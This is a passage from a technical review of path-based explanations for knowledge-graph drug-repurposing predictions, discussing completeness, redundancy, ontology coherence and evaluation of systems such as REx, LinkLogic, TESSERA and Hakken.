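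There is always more detail to add, such as how sunitinib reaches the tumour or how the receptor changes shape, so perfect completeness isn't a sensible goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports that the philosopher Carl Craver, whom some critics take to favour ever more detail, accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation is often unwieldy. Scientists leave details out for good practical reasons, and experts differ in how much detail they want.

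### Joint, alternative and redundant paths

The number of paths an explanation needs depends on how the paths relate to one another. Joint paths must act together to produce the effect, while alternative paths can each produce it alone. Redundant paths rest on the same evidence, so adding more of them doesn't strengthen the case.

Consider three paths through receptors that sunitinib blocks:

- sunitinib → *inhibits* → VEGFR1 → *participates in* → angiogenesis → *contributes to* → renal cancer
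- sunitinib → *inhibits* → VEGFR2 → *participates in* → angiogenesis → *contributes to* → renal cancer
- sunitinib → *inhibits* → PDGFRB → *participates in* → angiogenesis → *contributes to* → renal cancer

Merging them gives one graph with six entities and seven links, because all three paths end with the same link. That graph would look the same in each of these imaginary situations:

- The tumour can grow blood vessels with the help of any one receptor, so the drug has to block all three (joint).
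- The tumour needs all three receptors to grow blood vessels, so blocking any one is enough (alternative).
- All three "inhibits" links come from one experiment that didn't distinguish between the receptors (redundant).

Suppose each path has an 80% chance of being correct. For the joint and alternative cases, suppose also that an error in one path doesn't make an error in another more likely.

| Relationship | Chance that the explanation holds | Is one path enough? | Does losing one path matter? |
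|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 | No | Yes |
| Alternative | 1 − 0.2³ ≈ 0.99 | Yes | No |
| Redundant | 0.80 | Yes | No |

A reader who sees only the merged graph can't tell whether the explanation is nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not. Testing one path at a time would separate joint paths from alternative and redundant ones, but telling the last two apart requires checking where the links came from.

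The difficulty comes from the graph format. Klamt, Haus and Theis (2009) explain in *Hypergraphs and Cellular Networks* that an ordinary link connects only two things, so it can't show that two causes must occur together. In their example, A and B promote the activity of D, and C suppresses it. An ordinary graph shows three separate links into D, but the actual rule might be that D becomes active when A and B are both active, or when C is inactive. A hypergraph can express this rule because one of its links can start from several nodes, so A and B would share a link to D and C would have its own.

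Treating paths that are required together as alternatives can lead to wrong conclusions about treatment. *A methodology for the structural and functional analysis of signaling and regulatory networks* discusses a receptor and the molecule that binds to it, which must both be present to send a signal. In an ordinary graph, they are the starting points of two separate paths. Someone reading the graph would conclude that a drug has to block both paths to stop the signal, when blocking either one would be enough.

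Real mechanisms often combine both relationships. *Modeling approaches for qualitative and semi-quantitative analysis of cellular signaling networks* gives the conditions under which the receptors ErbB1 and ErbB3 form an active pair. In simplified form, they are:

active pair = (EGF or NRG1) and ErbB1 and ErbB3 and not ErbB2

Either EGF or NRG1 can serve as the signal, but both receptors are required. ErbB2 must also be absent, and a path made only of things that are present would omit this requirement.

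### One path of each type

REx handles completeness after its agent has finished searching. It groups the paths for a hypothesis by type. From each group, it keeps the path with the highest information content, which is REx's measure of specificity. It then merges these paths into one graph and adds classes from an ontology. Nunes and colleagues found an average of 12 relevant paths per hypothesis in Hetionet, and they take this as a reason to consider several paths when explaining a prediction.

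Keeping one path per type prevents a common kind of repetition. If sunitinib shares 30 side effects with other kidney cancer drugs, the explanation will include only one of them. But path type doesn't reliably show whether two paths repeat each other. The three receptor paths have the same type, so REx would keep only the one whose receptor scores as most specific. That would be right if the paths were redundant, but if they were joint, the explanation would omit two of the three receptors that the drug has to block.

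An explanation can also include too many paths, because paths of different types can contain nearly the same evidence. Nunes and colleagues compared REx's path types in Hetionet with an earlier list of important ones. Most of the unlisted types resembled listed ones but used "palliates" instead of "treats". REx could therefore keep two paths through the same side effect and second drug, one with "treats" and the other with "palliates".

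Adding paths doesn't necessarily supply the most important missing information. REx's merged explanation for vincristine and blood cancer includes the path through the gene TIA1 and two other cancer drugs, vinblastine and cytarabine. Vinblastine is chemically related to vincristine, and both can damage hearing. Cytarabine, like vincristine, treats lymphatic cancers. These additions strengthen the argument from similarity, but the explanation still doesn't mention the microtubules that vincristine disrupts.

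Merging paths can also create routes that nobody selected. If two paths share an entity in the middle, a reader can follow one path to that entity and continue along the other, so the merged graph contains four routes instead of two. If one path concerns a protein's role in the kidney and the other its role in the brain, each of the two new routes combines half of one mechanism with half of the other.

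### Leaving out repeated evidence

Other methods look for repetition more directly. *SAFRAN* (2021) describes a method of the same name that identifies redundant AnyBURL rules by comparing their predictions. It uses the Jaccard index, the number of predictions two rules share divided by the number that at least one of them makes. If two rules each make 100 predictions and share 80, the index is 80/120 ≈ 0.67. The method groups rules together if their index exceeds a threshold, which it sets separately for each relation and direction of prediction. An earlier paper on the method, *Scalable and interpretable rule-based link prediction for large heterogeneous knowledge graphs* (2020), calls the index a good sign of redundancy, but an imperfect one because graphs are incomplete. Two rules may seem to differ only because the graph lacks some of the links that would make their predictions coincide.

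Path methods can limit overlap in a similar way. *KARMA* (2026) selects paths one at a time and limits how many intermediate entities a new path may share with those already chosen. It starts with the paths whose intermediate entities appear most often among the candidates, so it tends to favour hubs, which REx's reward discourages. *Pairwise Ranking Outperforms Single-Action RL for Offline Explanation Selection* (2026) tests a stricter rule for explaining recommendations, selecting up to five paths that share no links.

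For sunitinib, the stricter rule would keep only one of the three receptor paths, because they all end with the link from angiogenesis to renal cancer. KARMA's rule would do the same if it allowed no shared entities. Both rules measure overlap in the graph, so they would discard joint paths as readily as redundant ones.

Kumar-Singh, Polleti and colleagues (2024), in *LinkLogic*, use the model's own behaviour to detect repetition. Their method explains the score that an embedding model gives to a triple. It makes 1,000 copies of the triple, each with small random changes to the vectors of the subject and object, and records the model's score for each copy. It also scores a set of candidate paths for each copy. These include single links and paths that touch only one of the two entities. A path's score is:

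path score = average over its links of −log(1 − f)

Here f is the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how plausible the link is. With natural logarithms, a link with a plausibility of 0.9 contributes 2.30 and one with 0.8 contributes 1.61, so a path made of these two links scores about 1.96.

LinkLogic then predicts the triple's score from a weighted sum of the path scores. It chooses weights of zero or more that minimise:

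(sum of squared prediction errors) + λ × (sum of the weights)

The explanation lists the paths with positive weights, from highest to lowest. The λ term penalizes every weight, so a path gets a positive weight only if it improves the prediction. If two paths' scores are highly correlated, the second adds little once the first is in the sum, and its weight usually drops to zero.

Kumar-Singh and colleagues tested this on family relations. For example, one path that explains why Leopold Mozart is Maria Mozart's parent runs through her brother Wolfgang, who is also Leopold's child. Each additional sibling provides another such path. A simple heuristic that kept all paths above a plausibility threshold returned more paths as the number of siblings grew, whereas LinkLogic returned a roughly constant number. The accuracy of LinkLogic's weighted sum rose between families with no siblings and families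 with one, then levelled off, so further siblings were evidently redundant.

LinkLogic doesn't remove every kind of repetition, however. This is its explanation for the Mozart example, after the researchers removed the direct statement that Maria is Leopold's child and before they added a sibling relation to the data:

| Weight | Path |
|---|---|
| 0.550 | Maria → *parent* → Anna → *spouse* → Leopold |
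| 0.329 | Leopold → *child* → Wolfgang |
| 0.312 | Maria → *parent* → Anna |
| 0.300 | Leopold → *spouse* → Anna → *child* → Maria |
| 0.061 | Leopold → *ethnicity* → Bavarians |

Three of the five entries follow the same route through Maria's mother, once forwards, once backwards and once in part. The model may score a relation and its reverse differently enough that each gets some weight. The weights also can't show whether paths work jointly, because a weighted sum adds each path's contribution separately.

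LinkLogic's short explanations also leave out much of the model's behaviour. In a broader test on 13 relations, explanations of true triples contained 1.9 paths on average and accounted for only 29% of the variation in the model's score. Explanations of false triples averaged 0.2 paths, so LinkLogic rarely offered a reason for a false triple. This is an advantage over methods that search for any supporting path.

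### TESSERA

Jakhar and colleagues try to avoid repetition while the search is still running. Their system, TESSERA, builds paths link by link with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It explores many sequences of steps and returns more often to those that look promising. Each round has four stages:

1. Starting from the drug, TESSERA follows the most promising steps until it reaches a partial path that it has not yet extended.
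2. A language model rates this partial path.
3. TESSERA adds the rating to the record of every step on the path.
4. It lists the possible next steps, and a language model ranks them.

The list of next steps can be long, so TESSERA shortens it to the neighbours closest to the disease, and adds entities of important types if the list has too few of them. It measures closeness by how often a random walk that keeps restarting at the disease visits each entity. The language model compares the remaining steps in small, overlapping batches. The overlap lets TESSERA combine the results into one ranking, which it then converts into probabilities.

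In the first stage, TESSERA chooses the step with the highest value of:

Q + c × P × √(visits to all steps from this point) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average rating of the paths that began with this step, P is the probability from the ranking, N is the number of earlier visits to the step, and c controls how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has made 16 visits from this point. A step with Q = 0.5, P = 0.3 and nine visits has a value of 0.5 + 0.3 × 4 ÷ 10 = 0.62. A step with Q = 0.3, P = 0.4 and three visits has a value of 0.3 + 0.4 × 4 ÷ 4 = 0.70. TESSERA would choose the second step despite its lower average because it has explored that step less.

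The rating in the second stage discourages repetition. The language model compares the partial path with others of similar length and rates how much it would add to the complete paths already found. TESSERA averages all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, then rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. On a five-point scale, if the model gives 4 and 5 a probability of 50% each, the average is 4.5, which becomes 0.75.

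TESSERA accepts every path that reaches the disease and merges them all into the final explanation. It therefore uses the ratings to guide the search, but never to reject a complete path. The merged graph also omits the judgements about what each path added, so a reader still can't tell whether the paths explain the link jointly or as alternatives.

### TESSERA's results

Jakhar and colleagues first ran TESSERA on a graph made by merging DrugMechDB's mechanisms. They chose 15 drug–disease pairs and compared TESSERA's explanation for each with the curators' version. They tested each pair with three different language models rating the partial paths, for 45 runs in total. "Curated" entities in the table are those in the curators' mechanism for the same pair.

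| What they compared | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Direct links | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Which curated entities lead to which others, by any route | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Exact paths, ignoring those with uncurated entities | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| Exact paths, counting all | 0.27 | 0.33 |

TESSERA found most of the right entities but often connected them differently from the curators. Some of these differences arose because TESSERA sometimes linked two entities directly where the curators had included a step between them. Accepting links that skipped one such step raised the precision for links from 0.44 to 0.50.

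The fall in precision for exact paths, from 0.84 to 0.27, shows how much TESSERA added. Both rows have the same number of matching paths, so 0.27 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 32% of the paths compared stayed within curated entities. The other 68% passed through at least one entity that the curators hadn't included. Even with these additions, TESSERA found only a third of the curated paths.

Some of the additions are probably correct. Jakhar and colleagues examined one explanation for each pair and found that 12 of the 15 added biological detail, such as a signalling pathway. DrugMechDB's curators also combined related steps, so low precision partly reflects their preference for short accounts. But nine explanations inserted an unnecessary symptom or similar feature before the disease, such as "hypertension" before "hypertensive disorder".

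This graph was also easy to search. It has only 5,128 entities, with an average of two outgoing links each. Every link comes from a curated mechanism, so TESSERA's paths could include links that were irrelevant to the drug but were unlikely to include false ones.

Jakhar and colleagues then used the much denser Multiscale Interactome. It has no curated paths to compare with, so they relied on ratings out of 5 from the language models, which had drug descriptions and DrugMechDB's mechanisms for reference. Conciseness had by far the lowest median ratings, at 2.34 to 2.47, compared with 3.64 to 3.71 for completeness. Biological plausibility and mechanistic coherence had slightly higher medians than completeness, between 3.70 and 3.87. The same three models had also rated partial paths during the searches, so their ratings may have been biased towards explanations that suited their own preferences.

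Completeness and conciseness don't always conflict. Using a language model to rank the next steps made the explanations more concise and raised their ratings for completeness. A poor search can include irrelevant paths and miss important ones, so a better search can improve both. A trade-off becomes unavoidable only after the easy improvements to the search have been made.

There may also be no single best set of paths. Jakhar and colleagues compared the explanations that different language models helped to produce for the same drug–disease pair. In 49% of these comparisons, the two explanations shared less than half of their combined links, but their average ratings were within half a point of each other. The explanations may have described different but equally good mechanisms, or the judges may have been unable to tell which was better.

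All of these results come from 15 pairs, a limit that Jakhar and colleagues attribute to the cost of running the language models. They give a 95% confidence interval of 0.18 to 0.37 for the lowest precision, 0.27. They calculated it by resampling the 45 runs as if they were independent, but each pair appears in three runs, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

### Links missing from the graph

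A search can find every useful path in a graph and still give an incomplete explanation, because the graph has gaps. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues checked how many of DrugMechDB's 10,184 distinct associations also appear in MechRepoNet, a graph that combines 18 data sources. Only 2,924 (29%) do, even when the relation doesn't have to match.

The gaps add up along a path. MechRepoNet contains 61% of the links between a drug and a protein, 40% of those between a protein and a biological process, and 56% of those between a process and a disease. If the gaps were independent, it would contain all three links of a path like sunitinib's protein path only about 14% of the time:

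0.61 × 0.40 × 0.56 ≈ 0.14

Links between two biological processes are almost entirely absent, at 0.4%, so a mechanism with two consecutive processes would nearly always be missing the link between them.

*KGML-xDTD*, a paper on predicting drug treatments and their mechanisms, reports a similar problem with another large graph. The graph contained a three-link path made up entirely of entities from the curated mechanism for only 472 of the 3,327 drug–disease pairs in an earlier version of DrugMechDB. Likely reasons include missing links and errors in matching entities between the two sources.

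A program that can't find the real mechanism may still return other paths, such as analogies with similar drugs. The resulting explanation can look complete because nothing in it shows that the mechanism is missing.

*Hakken* (Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues, 2026) predicts undocumented relations between scientific concepts and explains each prediction with paths. One search mode uses only recorded links. The other also accepts unrecorded links that the prediction model scores as plausible. For example, this second mode could use a path through protein C to explain a prediction that drug A treats disease B, even if no source records that drug A interacts with protein C.

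The second mode builds a path by trial and error. It picks a relation and another entity at random, and the prediction model scores the link they form with the current entity. If the score reaches a set threshold, the search adds the link and continues from the new entity. Otherwise it tries again, up to a fixed number of times. The last link must end at the object of the hypothesis, so only its relation can vary.

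Such a search could waste a lot of effort. Hakken's biomedical graph has 254,806 entities and 23 relations, which gives about 5.9 million possible links at each step before the last. If 1,000 were plausible, a random guess would succeed about once in 5,900 tries. The choice of intermediate entities also doesn't depend on the object, so the search may reach the last step at an entity with no plausible link to that object.

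Hakken scores each path for sufficiency by estimating the prediction's score with only that path in the graph, and for necessity by estimating it with the path removed. To avoid retraining the prediction model, it makes these estimates with a graph neural network that imitates the model. Hakken then moves paths with different intermediate entities up the list, so that users don't see several versions of one explanation.

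The necessity score can't assess unrecorded links, because removing a link that was never in the graph changes nothing. For a path made entirely of such links, the score would reflect only the network's error in imitating the original model. The sufficiency score still works, since Hakken can add the links and check the network's prediction.

A plausible link may also be false. If each link in a three-link path had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole path would have a 51% chance of being true. Such estimates come from the same model that made the prediction, so an error in the model could affect both the prediction and its explanation.

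LinkLogic can also use unrecorded links, and some of these are false. To explain why Edith Frank was Anne Frank's parent, it used a link between Anne and her sister, Margot, labeled "spouse". The data had no sibling relation at that point, and Kumar-Singh and colleagues suggest that the model substituted "spouse" because both relations hold in either direction. They found ten such cases. When they added a sibling relation and retrained the model, it correctly identified six of the ten pairs as siblings. A false link can therefore reflect a real connection but give the wrong relation. In a drug explanation, that could mean reporting that a drug inhibits a protein it actually activates.

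Besold and colleagues had a laboratory test three of Hakken's predictions, and the results supported two of them. One was that the gene TP53 affects the activity of another gene, BAMBI. Researchers raised the level of TP53's protein in liver cancer cells and measured a modest increase in BAMBI's activity. The experiments tested whether changing one end of each predicted relation affected the other, but did not test the steps on the explanatory paths. Hakken had also used only the shortest recorded paths for these predictions, so the results give no evidence about its search through unrecorded links.

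## Universal coherence: does the path fit what is already known?

A predicted link may contradict established knowledge, and so may a link entered in the graph by mistake. A program can detect these contradictions only if it has explicit rules about what can't be true, and most biomedical graphs don't include such rules.

### Three kinds of coherence

Keas's three coherential virtues apply to a path explanation as follows:

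- **Internal consistency:** the steps don't contradict one another. An explanation fails if it includes both "sunitinib inhibits VEGFR2" and "sunitinib activates VEGFR2".
- **Internal coherence:** the steps belong together. Keas's typical failure is an ad hoc hypothesis, an addition that solves one isolated problem and explains nothing else. An unrecorded link that a search adds only to reach the disease would be similar.
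- **Universal coherence:** the whole explanation fits well-founded knowledge outside itself. Keas's example of a failure is the steady-state theory of the universe. It required new matter to appear continually, which conflicted with the conservation of matter and energy.

Under Keas's definition, a theory has universal coherence if it fits well with other knowledge (the strong form) or is merely not obviously contrary to it (the weak form). A path through a protein that nobody has studied could easily meet the weak form, because there is nothing for it to contradict. *SoK* (2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, similarly separates claims that contradict existing knowledge from claims that lack support. Logic can test for contradiction but cannot supply the evidence needed for support.

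### How a reasoner rejects a path

A plain set of triples can't contradict itself. It can contain both (sunitinib, inhibits, VEGFR2) and (sunitinib, activates, VEGFR2), because a program treats "inhibits" and "activates" as just two different labels. Nunes and colleagues point out that many popular scientific graphs have no ontology-backed schema, which limits how well anyone can check their logical coherence.

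Two general statements, or axioms, can be enough to change this. Suppose a text-mining program confuses the gene TIA1 with TIA, the usual abbreviation for a transient ischaemic attack (a brief stroke), for which doctors prescribe aspirin. The program adds a false link to the graph, and a search then returns this path:

aspirin → *treats* → TIA1 → *associated with* → blood cancer

The ontology contains these axioms:

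1. Whatever a drug treats is a disease.
2. Nothing is both a disease and a gene.

A reasoner is a program that derives the logical consequences of an ontology. From the path's first link and axiom 1, it derives that TIA1 is a disease. The graph also lists TIA1 as a gene. Axiom 2 is a disjointness axiom, which declares that two classes have no members in common. It rules out TIA1 being both a gene and a disease, so the reasoner reports a contradiction. Without axiom 2, the reasoner would derive that TIA1 is both and report no problem.

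The reasoner has to check the path as a whole. Suppose the graph didn't record what kind of thing TIA1 is, but the path also included a link stating that TIA1 encodes a protein. If a third axiom stated that only genes encode proteins, each link would be possible by itself, but the two would contradict each other.

Disjointness axioms are often scarce. *Uberon, an integrative multi-species anatomy ontology* reports 410 between classes and another 751 stating that two body parts, such as the brain and the spinal cord, have no parts in common. ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals, keeps explicit disjointness axioms in a separate module. But *Box embeddings for extending ontologies* notes that for most pairs of ChEBI classes, it is unclear from the ontology whether they can overlap. For instance, ChEBI contains no molecule that is both an acid anhydride and a selenium compound, although such a molecule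 is chemically feasible.

Finding no contradictions may therefore mean very little. *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* (2026) describes a test of machine-written ontology definitions in which a reasoner found contradictions with Uberon but none with the 2023 release of the Disease Ontology. The paper links the lack of contradictions to the fact that very few Disease Ontology terms have strong constraints.

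Where no ontology exists, a program can try to learn the constraints from the graph. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) uses counts of known facts to estimate which relations can't hold together, which chains of relations imply another relation, and which relations have only one value. This might catch a claim that a drug both inhibits and activates the same protein. It would miss the TIA1 error because it doesn't detect type mismatches.

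Learned checks are also only approximate. *SoK* cites methods that reportedly run at least ten times faster than classical reasoners and agree with them 95% of the time, but warns that an approximate check "is not a certificate". If 20 of 1,000 paths were contradictory, a check with 95% agreement could miss all of them.

### REx adds classes to its paths

Nunes and colleagues address universal coherence by connecting each graph to two ontologies, the National Cancer Institute Thesaurus (NCIT) and ChEBI. They use a program called AML for ontology alignment, finding entries in different sources that stand for the same thing. For example, AML would match the graph's entry for sunitinib to the ontology's entry for the same drug.

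REx then adds classes to the merged paths:

explanation = selected paths + lowest common ancestor of each entity and the next one on its path

The lowest common ancestor of two entities is the most specific class that includes both. For example, sunitinib and sorafenib are both antineoplastic agents and both kinase inhibitors (drugs that block a family of signalling enzymes). If the ontology places kinase inhibitors under antineoplastic agents, then "kinase inhibitor" is their lowest common ancestor.

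Nunes and Pesquita (2024), in *Drug Repurposing Hypothesis Validation with Knowledge-infused Explanations*, give two examples from a forerunner of REx. One path links aminophylline to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) through asthma, because the drug treats asthma and both diseases cause attacks of breathlessness. The ontology also classes both diseases as chronic lung disorders. The other path links vinorelbine to breast cancer through eribulin, a breast cancer drug that binds the same protein. The ontology adds two classes to this path, "Vinca-Domain Binding Agent" and "Organo-nitrogen Compound".

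The first of these two classes is useful because drugs that bind at the vinca domain disrupt microtubules, as vincristine does. That is closer to a mechanism than anything in the original path. The second class is almost uninformative because so many drugs contain nitrogen. "Antineoplastic agent" in the class path has the same weakness.

The useful classes in these examples also connect entities that aren't neighbours. A symptom comes between asthma and COPD, and a gene between vinorelbine and eribulin. REx's formula compares only neighbours. These are often of different kinds, such as a drug and a gene, and the most specific class that includes both is likely to be very broad.

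This step adds context, but it can't count against a path. REx adds a common ancestor if two entities have one and otherwise leaves the path unchanged. Nunes and colleagues describe no check for contradictions. In the TIA1 example, the enriched explanation could include the false link to aspirin along with some correct ontology classes, which might make the mistake look better supported. Their ablations don't remove the ontology step, so REx's accuracy figures provide no evidence about the step's value.

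### Ontologies that contradict each other

Once a graph is aligned with ontologies, someone could run a reasoner over both, though the ontologies may already contradict each other. *Towards semantic interoperability* (Slater, Gkoutos and Hoehndorf, 2020) combined the nine core ontologies of the OBO Foundry, a biomedical collection with shared design principles. Of the 207,105 classes in the combined ontology, 636 were unsatisfiable, meaning that nothing could belong to them without causing a contradiction. Removing two axioms solved the problem.

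Slater and colleagues then added each of 132 ontologies to the repaired set, one at a time. Fifty of these combinations contained unsatisfiable classes, 312,398 different ones in total. About 9,000 of them were obsolete classes that the developers had made unsatisfiable on purpose. Most of the others came from a few disagreements, because every subclass of an unsatisfiable class is also unsatisfiable. Removing 117 axioms resolved all the cases.

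These disagreements could lead a reasoner to reject a sound path. Slater and colleagues give the example of an axiom that nothing is both a disease and a phenotype (an observable trait, such as a symptom). Hypertension has entries in both the Disease Ontology and the Human Phenotype Ontology. If an alignment treated the two entries as the same thing, a reasoner with this axiom would reject every path through hypertension, even if all the links were true.

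### Entailed, contradictory or undetermined

A statement that passes a contradiction check can still be false. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (Mashkova and Hoehndorf, 2026) classifies candidate statements as entailed (they follow from the ontology), contradictory (they conflict with it), or undetermined (they do neither).

In their example, every PhD student is a student, nobody is both a student and a professor, and Alice is a PhD student. These facts entail "Alice is a student", contradict "Alice is a professor", and leave "Alice is a teaching assistant" undetermined.

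Standard accuracy measures ignore these differences. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares two models that wrongly predict who a woman is married to. One names the father of her child, and the other names her brother. Both answers count equally as errors, although only the second is impossible.

Mashkova and Hoehndorf propose four increasingly strict criteria for a model's scores:

| Criterion | Requirement |
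|---|---|
| Discrimination | Every entailed statement scores above every contradictory one |
| Logical admissibility | Every entailed or undetermined statement scores above every contradictory one |
| Monotonic logical faithfulness | Entailed statements score highest, undetermined ones come next, and contradictory ones score lowest |
| Probabilistic logical faithfulness | Scores also follow the share of possible situations in which each statement holds |

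"Faithfulness" here means agreement with the ontology, unlike the faithfulness of an explanation to a model.

The strictest criterion relies on counting models, which in logic are the possible situations that satisfy every axiom:

P(statement) = number of models in which the statement holds ÷ number of all models

Suppose the only axiom is that every PhD student is a student, and Alice is the only person. Alice may or may not be a student, and may or may not be a PhD student, which gives four combinations. The axiom excludes the one in which she is a PhD student but not a student. She is a student in two of the remaining three and a PhD student in one, so the values are 0.67 for student and 0.33 for PhD student.

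This measure reflects how much a statement rules out and uses no evidence about Alice. It favours vague statements over specific ones, so using it to choose explanations would work against the relevance criterion.

### Results for seven models

Mashkova and Hoehndorf tested seven embedding models on a small pizza ontology often used for teaching and on part of the Gene Ontology. ELEmbeddings, EmEL++ and Box2EL are designed to represent logical relations between classes. The table gives the pizza results for statements of the form "every C is a D". Higher is better in the first column of figures, where 0.50 is chance, and lower is better in the second.

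| Model | Entailed scores above contradictory | Undetermined scores no higher than contradictory | Correlation with model count | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELEmbeddings | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| EmEL++ | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Box2EL | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| BoxE | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ComplEx | 0.53 | 0.45 | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| DistMult | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
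| TransE | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

TransE had the best mean reciprocal rank (MRR), but in 61% of comparisons it scored an undetermined statement no higher than a contradictory one. The three logic-based models were better at recognising entailed statements, but they barely separated possible statements from impossible ones. No model met all four criteria throughout.

Results depended heavily on the kind of statement. On the first measure, the logic-based models averaged 0.97 for statements that two classes are disjoint and 0.50 for "every C has some relation to a D", the form closest to a link in a biomedical graph. They did worst, at 0.15, on statements that anything belonging to both of two classes also belongs to a third. Mashkova and Hoehndorf trace much of that failure to the released code for two of the models, which omits part of the published formula.

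The models do better at the top of the rankings. In the pizza test above, 94% to 99% of the top ten candidates were free of contradictions, depending on the model. In the matching Gene Ontology test, all of them were, for every model, though that test included only 38 contradictory statements. A researcher who reads only the first few predictions may therefore see few impossible ones, even if the model ranks the rest badly.

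Training causes part of the problem. Models usually learn from randomly corrupted statements as negative examples, and these include undetermined statements as well as contradictory ones, so training lowers the scores of possible discoveries along with those of impossibilities. Mashkova and Hoehndorf used only contradictory statements as negative examples for the three logic-based models. Ordering errors fell in all 12 combinations of model and statement type, with the largest drop from 61% to 48%. But ranking accuracy tended to fall too, and most ordering error rates stayed above 43%.

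These experiments tested scores for single statements, not path explanations, but they matter for methods such as Hakken, which can build paths from unrecorded links that a model scores as plausible. A high score doesn't show that a link is even logically possible, so such links need a separate check.

A path-finding program could also label paths with the three groups, so that users don't mistake "no contradiction found" for "supported". *Benchmarking Automated Knowledge Graph Construction from Semi-Structured Data* (2026) already counts incompatible and undetermined statements separately when assessing automatically built graphs.

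### Steps that are true in different settings

A path can pass every logical check and still combine facts that never hold together. Consider a path with these three steps:

| Step | Where researchers observed it |
|---|---|
| The drug inhibits a protein | Human cells in a dish, at 100 times the dose patients can take |
| The protein drives a process | Mouse liver |
| The process contributes to the disease | Human kidney |

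Each step in a path may be true without all three occurring in any one patient. A triple has no field for dose, species or tissue, so the graph shows an unbroken path even when the steps hold under different conditions. A reasoner can't detect the mismatch without those details.

Leaving out context can also create false contradictions. The signalling protein TGF-β restrains the growth of many early tumours but helps advanced ones spread. If an axiom stated that nothing can both promote and suppress cancer, a reasoner would reject an explanation that included both facts.

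*Contexts and contradictions* (Sosa, 2023), a thesis on drug repurposing from published literature, adds cell types and tissues to the relations extracted from papers. With such labels, a program could check whether neighbouring steps in a path occur in overlapping cell types or tissues. If one step occurs only in the brain and the next only in the spinal cord, a reasoner can use Uberon's spatial axioms to show that they share no location.

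However, a mechanism can still hold when its steps occur in different parts of the body. For example, renin from the kidneys raises blood pressure throughout the body. A rule that every step must occur in the same tissue would reject this true chain. The program would need data on whether something carries the effect from one place to the other, and whether the dose and species also match. When those data are missing, it should label the path "undetermined".

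### Coherence and discovery

An entailed statement already follows from existing knowledge, so deriving it is not an empirical discovery. Mashkova and Hoehndorf place candidate discoveries among the undetermined statements, but their criteria rank entailed statements first. That ranking suits a test of logical accuracy, but a researcher looking for new treatments would set the entailed statements aside and start with the undetermined ones.

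Coherence and novelty don't conflict when the steps of an explanation are all well established but the conclusion is new, as when a known drug target turns out to matter in another disease.

They do conflict when the discovery shows that accepted knowledge is wrong. Until the 1980s, most doctors thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren then identified *Helicobacter pylori* as a major cause of stomach ulcers, and antibiotics became a standard treatment. Suppose an ontology from 1980 had contained the axiom that no bacterium can infect the stomach. A reasoner would have rejected this path:

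amoxicillin → *kills* → *H. pylori* → *infects* → stomach lining → *site of* → stomach ulcer

Requiring strict coherence would therefore have ruled out a successful case of drug repurposing. Keas acknowledges a related concern from the philosopher Helen Longino, who criticises versions of this virtue that inhibit new thinking. The strong form of universal coherence is also biased towards paths about well-studied diseases, which have more existing knowledge to agree with than paths about neglected ones.

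The best reply is that poor coherence can lower a hypothesis's rank without eliminating it. Suppose a drug has a 2% chance of working, and a conflict with accepted knowledge divides its odds by ten, leaving a chance of about 0.2%. Three independent laboratory tests then come out positive, and each result is eight times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't. The chance rises to about 51%, compared with 91% without the penalty. If the conflict had ruled the drug out entirely, its probability would be zero, and no number of positive tests could raise it.

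The size of the penalty should depend on which axiom the path violates. If a path conflicts with the axiom that a gene isn't a disease, the data almost certainly contain an error, because that axiom is a matter of classification. The axiom that bacteria can't infect the stomach is an empirical claim, which experiments can overturn. Reasoners can help to separate these cases. Slater and colleagues explain that a reasoner can return a small set of axioms that is enough to reproduce a contradiction. For the ulcer path, that set would include the claim about bacteria in the stomach, which a researcher could then test.

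## How path explanations are tested

Researchers have to look beyond a path itself to tell whether it describes a real mechanism. They have compared paths with lists of known path types, mechanisms written by curators, expert ratings, readers' guesses and laboratory results. Each comparison covers only some of the five criteria.

### Known path types

Nunes and colleagues assessed the relevance of REx's paths by comparing the path types with a list from the Hetionet study by Himmelstein and colleagues. They treated this list as ground truth, on the principle that a new explanation is more credible if it resembles a well-established causal structure.

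According to the paper, REx found 12 path types, of which eight matched the list and the "remaining 5" did not, but eight and five make 13. The share of matches could therefore be from 58% (seven of 12) to 67% (eight of 12).

The list is also a weak standard for judging mechanisms, because Himmelstein and colleagues selected path types for their predictive power. They trained a model to distinguish 755 known treatments from 29,044 other drug–disease pairs, using counts for 123 path types along with other inputs. The training method penalised large weights, which pushed the weights of unhelpful path types towards zero. Eleven types kept a clearly positive weight. Seven of these contain a "treats" link, so they predict a new treatment by analogy with an existing one. In the type with the largest weight, the drug binds the same protein as another drug that treats the disease.

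PoLo's results also suggest that matching the list is weak evidence of quality. PoLo's training rewards path types from the same Hetionet study, so its paths should match the list well. But when biomedical experts compared four systems' explanations for drug repurposing in 2026, they gave PoLo's the lowest ratings.

Comparing types also ignores the particular entities on a path. A path through an epilepsy drug's target can have the same type as one through an enzyme that breaks the drug down, so both would count as matches.

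### Mechanisms written by curators

DrugMechDB is a better test of causal detail because its curators set out to describe how each drug works. The share of curated steps that a method recovers also gives some indication of how complete its explanations are.

*KGML-xDTD* (2023) describes an early test of this kind. The researchers trained an agent using about 397,000 "demonstration paths", which they built from known drug targets and from how often publications mention two entities together. They then ranked all three-link paths between each drug and disease. A path counted as correct if all four of its entities appeared in the curated mechanism, regardless of the relations between them.

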